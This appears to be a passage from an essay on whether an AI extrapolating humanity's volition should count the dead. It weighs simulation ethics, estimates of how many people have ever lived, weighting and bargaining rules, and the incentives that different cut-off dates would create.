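An AI could try to recover Tomas by building a model so detailed that the model itself could think and suffer. In 2004, people asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI couldn't predict someone without creating another person. He answered that he could imagine people roughly without bringing anyone into existence, and that an AI need only predict the general features of a person's volition. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict an individual's volition. He also worried that the ban might bias the results, or stop the AI from working out what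 people would think about some questions, such as which simulations are conscious, and he left the problem open.

This problem is worse with the dead. When the AI can read a person's brain, it only has to model one mind. For the farmer, it might generate millions of possible farmers, simulate each one's life, and keep those who would have left the traces that archaeologists found. If the models were conscious, the AI would have created millions of people, most of them unlike anyone who ever lived, and made each of them live through the death of a son.

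The reconstructions the AI kept would still be guesses. If it built a conscious model from Ines's frozen brain, the model might have some claim to be Ines. But a conscious farmer built from a ruined shrine and the habits of his region would be a new person with invented memories and wishes of his own. He might deserve a place in the bargain as one of the living, but he couldn't speak for the dead farmer.

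### Speaking for a crowd

Coarser models avoid this danger, and they work better for groups than for individuals. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be unable to predict any one person well and yet be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal. Errors about separate people partly cancel out. If the AI's error about each of $N$ people is typically $\sigma$, and its error about the culture they share is typically $\tau$, then its error about their average is roughly

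$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\tau^2}$$

With a million people and a $\sigma$ of 0.3, the individual errors average out to 0.0003. But a $\tau$ of 0.1 remains 0.1 however many people there are, because a mistake about the culture affects everyone in it the same way. Relying on a library written by a tenth of the population would produce this kind of mistake.

Yudkowsky thought that rough estimates might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures that nearly everyone would want. He wondered whether crude models built from very little information could get some of this right. That seems plausible for the dead too. An AI doesn't have to know the farmer to conclude that he would want children fed. It is much less plausible that rough estimates would be enough for Ana and Ben's dispute over the stars, where people might still disagree after learning everything relevant.

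An estimate of what a group wanted can represent its members if all that matters is the total on each side. If an AI knew that 70% of the villagers wanted the shrine, it could give each side the right share of the vote without knowing anyone's name. Members of parliament also represent thousands of people they have never met, though those people, unlike the dead, can write to them, complain, and vote them out.

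Yudkowsky accepted that a solution chosen for the "statistical aggregate of humankind" might not match the best decision of any actual person. He said he would still like to know that his own choices had contributed, because that would give him a sense of taking part, but he guessed that CEV could work without it. The dead can't have that feeling either way, but if they can lose anything, they could lose the outcome they themselves wanted.

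Group estimates are weakest when a person cared about something particular, such as a grave, a promise or thirty years' work. If people have posthumous interests, they are often of this kind. Hardly anyone in Tomas's town cared about his grandmother's language. An AI that knew only what people in the town usually wanted would conclude that he didn't care about it either, and it might let the archive throw out his dictionary on his behalf. The runaway daughter would fare worse, because her share of the weight would support the family duty she had fled.

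When the AI has only a group average, designers could enter the farmer's culture in the bargain as a single party instead of as a million farmers who all think alike. If that party had the same total weight as the million farmers, the agreement would be the same, but nobody could mistake one estimate for the separate views of a million people.

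## How would counting the dead change each group's share?

A designer who entered the farmer's whole culture as one party would still have to give that party a weight, and the obvious choice is the number of people who have belonged to it. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, last revised with data from 2022, gives the most widely quoted count of everyone ever born, about 117 billion. About 8.2 billion people are alive now, so about 109 billion, or 93% of everyone ever born, are dead.

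Nobody has population data for more than 99% of human existence, so the Bureau's demographers rely on assumptions. They start with two people in 190,000 BCE, take rough estimates of world population at later dates, and assume steady growth from each date to the next. They then multiply the average population in each period by an assumed birth rate, which is 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to 1 CE and 60 for most of the time from then until 1750. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, for example, the population grows from 5 million to 300 million and averages about 72 million, so the number of births is

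$$72\text{ million}\times 0.08\times 8{,}000\approx 46\text{ billion}$$

The same arithmetic doesn't reproduce the figure of 1.1 billion births for 50,000 to 8000 BCE. That figure comes from older editions, which began with two people in 50,000 BCE. Kaneda and Haub (2021) added about 8 billion births from before that date, so the period now starts with 2 million people, but its figure is still 1.1 billion. At the Bureau's birth rate, growth from 2 million to 5 million people would mean about 11 billion births in the period and a total closer to 127 billion. This correction would raise the dead's share by only half a percentage point.

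Estimates of how many people have ever lived depend on the method used. Carl Haub estimated 105 billion in his original article, *How many people have ever lived on earth?* (1995). Scientific American applied two methods to the Population Reference Bureau's 2011 data and got about 93 billion and more than 140 billion. In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) regard anything from 50 to 150 billion as plausible. The dead would be 84% of the total at the bottom of that range and 95% at the top, so they are a large majority on any of these counts.

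### When and where they lived

| Born | Births (billions) | Share of everyone ever born |
|---|---|---|
| 190,000–50,000 BCE | 7.9 | 6.7% |
| 50,000–8000 BCE | 1.1 | 1.0% |
| 8000 BCE–1 CE | 46.0 | 39.3% |
| 1–1200 | 26.6 | 22.7% |
| 1200–1650 | 12.8 | 10.9% |
| 1650–1750 | 3.2 | 2.7% |
| 1750–1850 | 4.0 | 3.5% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.9 | 2.5% |
| 1900–1950 | 3.4 | 2.9% |
| 1950–2022 | 9.1 | 7.8% |

These shares are based on the Population Reference Bureau's birth figures. About 81% of the dead were born between 8000 BCE and 1750. Some of them hunted or kept herds, but most probably lived in farming villages, so giving everyone equal weight would make premodern farmers by far the largest group in the bargain. People born between 1750 and 1900, when campaigns against slavery and for wider voting rights spread, would have only 6% of the total weight.

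The Bureau doesn't divide its births by region. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben published regional populations from 400 BCE to 2000 for INED, France's national institute for demographic studies, and combining his figures with the Bureau's gives a rough answer. The calculation assumes that all regions had the same birth rate at any given time, and that the population before 400 BCE was spread across the world much as it was over the following four centuries. It covers the 95.5 billion people born between 8000 BCE and 1900, who make up seven-eighths of the dead.

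| Region | Share of births, 8000 BCE–1900 | Share of people alive in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| China and Korea | 21% | 21% |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 19% | 22% |
| Europe, including Russia | 19% | 13% |
| Southwest Asia | 17% | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 8% | 11% |
| The Americas | 6% | 14% |
| Japan and the rest of Asia | 5% | 13% |
| North Africa | 5% | 2% |
| Oceania | under 1% | under 1% |

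China and India would keep roughly the share they have among the living. Southwest Asia, where farming began early, would have four times its present share, and the Americas less than half of theirs. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose more than the table shows, because its share of the living has risen since 2000, to about 15%.

These figures also depend on whose ancestors were counted. According to INED, early states listed taxpayers, soldiers and temple workers, and the surviving lists are most complete for the Chinese and Roman empires. There is less information for India, Japan and Iran, even less for the Americas, and almost none for sub-Saharan Africa. Biraben put the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived at little more than 40 million, but noted that other scholars believe it was much higher. If they are right, the peoples destroyed by conquest and disease should have a larger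 share than the table shows.

### Children, years and fading weights

Many of the dead never grew up, since about half of all children in premodern societies around the world died before the end of puberty, according to Our World in Data. *Mortality in the past* (Roser, 2023) reports that the chance of surviving childhood has since risen to 96%.

A designer might therefore count only people who reached a certain age. *How many old people have ever lived?* (Sánchez-Romero, Ediev and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the world's population by age from two sets of historical estimates. One set implies 113 billion births up to 2010 and the other 77 billion, but both imply that about 47 billion people reached the age of 15, because the reconstruction with more births also has more child deaths. Nearly 11% of those 47 billion were alive in 2010, so a cutoff of 15 would give the dead about 89% of the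 weight, only a little less than before.

The same figures imply that between 40% and 60% of the dead died before they were 15, so children may be the majority of the dead if everyone ever born counts equally. A girl who died at two had no views on duty or freedom, so an AI extrapolating her volition would have to invent the upbringing she never had. Living infants raise a milder form of the same problem, but they are a small part of the living.

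Another rule would weight people by how long they lived. Fabiano and Clare estimate a total of about 3.7 trillion years of human life, including the years that people now alive can still expect. The living account for about 15% of those years and the dead for 85%. If only years already lived count, the living have about 8%, because their average age is a little over 30.

Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) also gives the living 15%, but it puts the midpoint of all human experience at 1309 CE, whereas Fabiano and Clare's figures put it around 500 CE. The share of the living would rise to 22% under the Population Reference Bureau's assumption that people lived only about ten years on average for most of history. Fabiano and Clare find this implausible, since people in hunter-gatherer societies live more than thirty years on average.

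Weighting people by years lived is awkward because someone murdered at 20 gets a quarter of the weight of someone who died at 80. Mulgan's scheme, which gave each person ten votes to use over a lifetime, gave more weight to people who died young because they left more votes unused.

Weight could also fade with time since death. Suppose it halves every $h$ years, so that someone who died $t$ years ago has a weight of

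$$2^{-t/h}$$

The Bureau's figures for births and population imply how many people died in each period. Based on those numbers, the dead would have about 31% of the total weight if $h$ is 50 years, 45% if it is 100 and 82% if it is 1,000. With a half-life of 100 years, people who died after 1900 would have two-thirds of the dead's weight. The farmer, who has been dead for 35 half-lives, would have about one 34-billionth of a living person's weight.

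This rule avoids the sudden loss of weight at death that seemed unfair to Ines. It suits anyone who thinks claims depend on a continuing relationship between the dead and the living. But if the farmer's claim rests on his own interests, it is hard to see why it should halve every century when those interests haven't changed.

### Weight for those who left records

A designer might prefer to give more weight to people whose wishes an AI can estimate well. Suppose, for illustration, that a living person has a weight of 1, someone who died after 1950 has 0.3, someone who died between 1850 and 1950 has 0.05, someone who died between 1650 and 1850 has 0.01, and everyone earlier has 0.001. The dead would have about 16% of the total weight. People who died after 1950 would hold three-quarters of that 16%, though they make up less than 4% of the dead. The 86% of the dead who died before 1650 would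 have about 1% of the total weight.

Within each period, the rule would also favour people who could write and whose papers somebody kept. A plantation owner may have left diaries, letters and a will, while the people he held as slaves appear in his accounts as a first name and a price. The rule would give him almost full weight and them almost none, because of the injustice he did them. This would make a large difference to the total, since Fabiano and Clare estimate that people have spent nearly a quarter of all life-years as slaves, though they say this may be the trickiest of their estimates.

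When an AI has poor evidence about what a person valued, it can divide her weight among the values she might have held. Reducing her weight would treat the lack of evidence as a sign that she had less at stake. A designer might still reduce it to keep most of the future from depending on guesses, but this would mostly benefit people who had power in their own time.

| Rule | Share of weight held by the dead |
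|---|---|
| Everyone ever born counts equally | 93% |
| Only people who reached 15 count | 89% |
| Weight by years lived, including expected years | 85% |
| Weight halves every 1,000 years after death | 82% |
| Weight halves every 100 years after death | 45% |
| Weight halves every 50 years after death | 31% |
| Weight by quality of records (illustrative) | 16% |
| Only the living count | 0% |

### A fraction of a vote each

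The simplest compromise gives every dead person the same fraction $a$ of a living person's weight. The dead's share is then

$$\frac{109a}{109a+8.2}$$

| Weight of each dead person ($a$) | Share held by the dead |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 1 | 93% |

The dead outnumber the living about thirteen to one, so giving each dead person a thirteenth of a vote would give the dead about half the total weight. A tenth of a vote each would give them a majority, though someone who thinks the dead matter a tenth as much as the living might expect that to be a small concession.

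The result is also sensitive to the demographers' assumptions when $a$ is small. If $a$ is 0.01, the dead have 5% of the weight if 50 billion people have ever lived and 15% if 150 billion have. A designer could avoid this by choosing the dead's share $s$ first and working out $a$ from it:

$$a=\frac{8.2}{109}\times\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the dead as a group had a fixed share of 10%, each dead person would have about 1/120 of a living person's weight. If new research raised the estimate of how many people lived in the Bronze Age by ten billion, that fraction would shrink, but the living would keep the same share.

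### Half the weight isn't half the outcome

Where the dead and the living agree, the division of weight between them makes no difference. Where the dead disagree with each other, much of their weight cancels out. Suppose a simple vote will decide between family duty and personal freedom. If 55% of the dead favour duty and 60% of the living favour freedom, duty wins only when the dead have more than two-thirds of the weight, because

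$$0.55s+0.40(1-s)>0.5$$

only when $s$ is greater than 2/3. If the dead had half the weight, they would lose the vote.

Cheap wishes reduce the dead's effect further. Suppose the dead and the living each bargain as a single party. The dead have a share $w$ of the weight, and a fraction $v$ of what they care about is undisturbed graves, kept promises and other things that cost almost nothing. The rest is a share of the stars, which the living also want. If both sides start from nothing, the Nash solution grants all the cheap wishes and gives the dead a fraction of the stars equal to

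$$w-(1-w)\frac{v}{1-v}$$

or nothing if this is negative. With half the weight and a $v$ of 0.2, they get 37.5% of the stars. Once $v$ is as large as $w$, they get none. So even with 93% of the weight, the dead would leave all the stars to the living if cheap wishes made up 93% of what they cared about. If the living already owed them the cheap wishes, the dead would get the full fraction $w$ of the stars as well. Nobody knows how large $v$ is for most of the dead.

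### When the dead drop out of the sum

Economists who rank possible futures have met a related problem. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child whose lifetime well-being would score 50 on some scale. If the aim is the highest average well-being among everyone who ever lives, they need to know how the ancient Egyptians fared. The child would raise the average if it is 40 so far, but lower it if it is 60. It seems odd that the right decision should depend on the lives of people long dead.

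Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, exclude such results with an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Informally, if some people's lives are already over, and went equally well whichever option we now choose, then how well they went shouldn't affect which option is better. From this and other conditions they derive a family of rules called critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which rank outcomes by

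$$\sum_i\left[g(u_i)-g(c)\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s well-being over their whole life, $g$ is an increasing function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off, and $c$ is the level of well-being a new life must reach to make the world better. An ancient Egyptian's well-being adds the same amount to both sides of any comparison we face now, so her term cancels and the couple can ignore it.

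The axiom still allows the past to matter. The working paper *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) argues that an ethically acceptable principle must take history into account to some extent. For example, how well a living woman's life goes as a whole depends partly on her childhood.

An AI can leave the dead out of its reckoning only if nothing we do now can change how well their lives went. Suppose publishing Tomas's dictionary would lower the well-being of the living by 1 unit and raise the value of his whole life from 60 to 62. His life is over, but its value differs between the two options, so his term doesn't cancel. If $g$ leaves the numbers unchanged, publishing is better by 1 unit. If the value of his life stays at 60 either way, publishing is worse by 1 unit.

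The most promising account of posthumous harm places the harm within the person's lifetime, so it fits this framework easily. But someone who applies the axiom to everyone who has died, without checking whether the options affect them, assumes that posthumous interests don't exist. A hedonist could consistently make that assumption. Anyone who accepts that Tomas loses something when the director throws out his manuscript can still apply the axiom to the Egyptian whose life the decision doesn't affect.

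The Nash formula works in much the same way. If the farmer gains equally from every available agreement, his factor multiplies all their scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect which one wins, however much weight he has.

The same article concludes that social discounting, which gives people's well-being less weight the later they live, has no place in such a framework. A weight that fades after death similarly discounts the past, since people count for less the longer ago they lived. A bargaining weight isn't a measure of moral importance, so the theorem doesn't rule out fading weights. But a designer who rejects discounting the future would need some other reason for discounting the past.

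### Five ways to write the rule

| Rule | Weight of the dead | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | 93% | Errors about past cultures shape nearly everything |
| Delegation | None at first | The living decide in their own case |
| Capped share | Whatever the cap allows | Nothing obvious fixes the cap |
| Protection of specific wishes | None, but some wishes are binding | It covers only wishes that people know about and can grant together |
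| Advisory role | None | The living can ignore the advice |

Suppose an AI averages people's views on a scale from 0 to 1, and its estimate of what the dead wanted is wrong by 0.1. The result would be wrong by about 0.09 under full inclusion and by 0.01 if the dead's share were capped at 10%. Under delegation, there would be no error unless the living chose to include the dead.

A cap would limit the dead's total share, but designers would still have to divide that share among them. Weighting each dead person equally would give about 81% of it to people born between 8000 BCE and 1750. Dividing it equally among the rows of the table of births would give the 2.9 billion people born between 1850 and 1900 as much as the 46 billion born between 8000 BCE and 1 CE. The size of the cap is just as hard to justify, because the arguments for posthumous interests don't imply a particular size. Under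 Mulgan's scheme, by contrast, the limit of a fifth followed from giving every citizen the same stock of votes.

Protecting specific wishes avoids these calculations. For wishes that don't come with an inheritance, a reader of *What We Owe the Past* proposed that you owe the dead at most what you would owe them if they were still alive. A woman whose father's dying wish was that she become an accountant could remain a musician, because she didn't have to obey him while he was alive. The archive director would have to publish the dictionary, because Tomas could have held her to her promise.

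Fulfilling the wishes of 109 billion dead people may take few resources if each wish requires little. In 1682, the economist William Petty estimated that 20 billion people had died since the beginning of the world. Fabiano and Clare recount that he added the 320 million people then alive and calculated that graves for all of them would take up a fifth of Ireland. With plots of the same size, graves for 109 billion people would take up slightly more than the whole island, which is less than a thousandth of the Earth's land. But if every farmer's descendants had to keep his fields, many families would have claims to the same land.

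In an advisory role, the dead would affect the outcome only by persuading the living. A bad reconstruction would do little harm unless the living believed it, but even a good one might not help the farmer, especially where his interests conflicted with those of the living.

Designers could also give the dead a stronger check without letting them choose the outcome. Arbital's entry proposes something like this for the people who helped build the AI, in case most of humanity turns out to be fundamentally selfish. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions agree on. It then extrapolates the contributors' volitions, weighted by how much each person contributed, and lets them approve or reject the result but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI starts again without the people who, once extrapolated, wouldn't care about anyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors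 reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely.

A vote of this kind could let the dead stop a future that nearly all of them would find horrible, while leaving the living free to choose among the rest. In the entry, contributors judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, with any strategic thoughts about holding out for something better deleted. The dead would need the same restriction, because if they could reject every future they disliked, they would have far more power than a 10% share gives them. Some of the dead, such as I. J. Good, might already belong in Arbital's version, which weights contributors by what they did and doesn't require them to be alive.

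### What a cut-off date rewards

The choice of rule also affects what people do before the AI runs. Suppose there are 100 people in two blocs of 50, and only those alive on a certain day will count. If 10 members of one bloc die before that day, the other bloc's share rises from 50% to

$$\frac{50}{90}\approx 56\%$$

If the dead keep their full weight, it stays at 50%. If each dead person has a weight of $a$, it becomes

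$$\frac{50}{90+10a}$$

The benefit of the extra weight depends on how the AI settles disagreements. Under majority rule, a single death would break the tie and give everything to the bloc that lost no one. If the blocs bargained over the same two questions as Ana and Ben, a 56% share would gain the larger bloc nothing, because the two sides would make the same trade until one had more than 70% of the weight. Reaching that share would require the deaths of 29 of the 50 rivals.

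Excluding the dead would affect incentives even if nobody committed murder. A bloc with younger members would gain if the project were delayed, and a government would gain by neglecting a disease among its opponents. Older people would have reason to press for an early start, even if the AI wasn't safe yet.

Giving the dead a small weight hardly changes these incentives. If $a$ is 0.075, which in the real world would give all the dead together half the total weight, the surviving bloc's share still rises to 55%. A cap also does little, because the ten rivals would join a pool of 109 billion dead people and have almost no effect on how the pool used its share. Weighting people by their records would also give a bloc a reason to burn its dead rivals' archives, since that would reduce their weight.

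The incentive to kill people for influence goes away only if those who die after the rule becomes known keep nearly all their weight. Designers could ensure this by fixing the list of people on the day of the agreement. Letting each person's weight fade slowly after death would also work, at least for deaths shortly before the AI runs. This gives designers no reason to include the farmer, who had already been dead for about 3,500 years and so could not be killed for influence.
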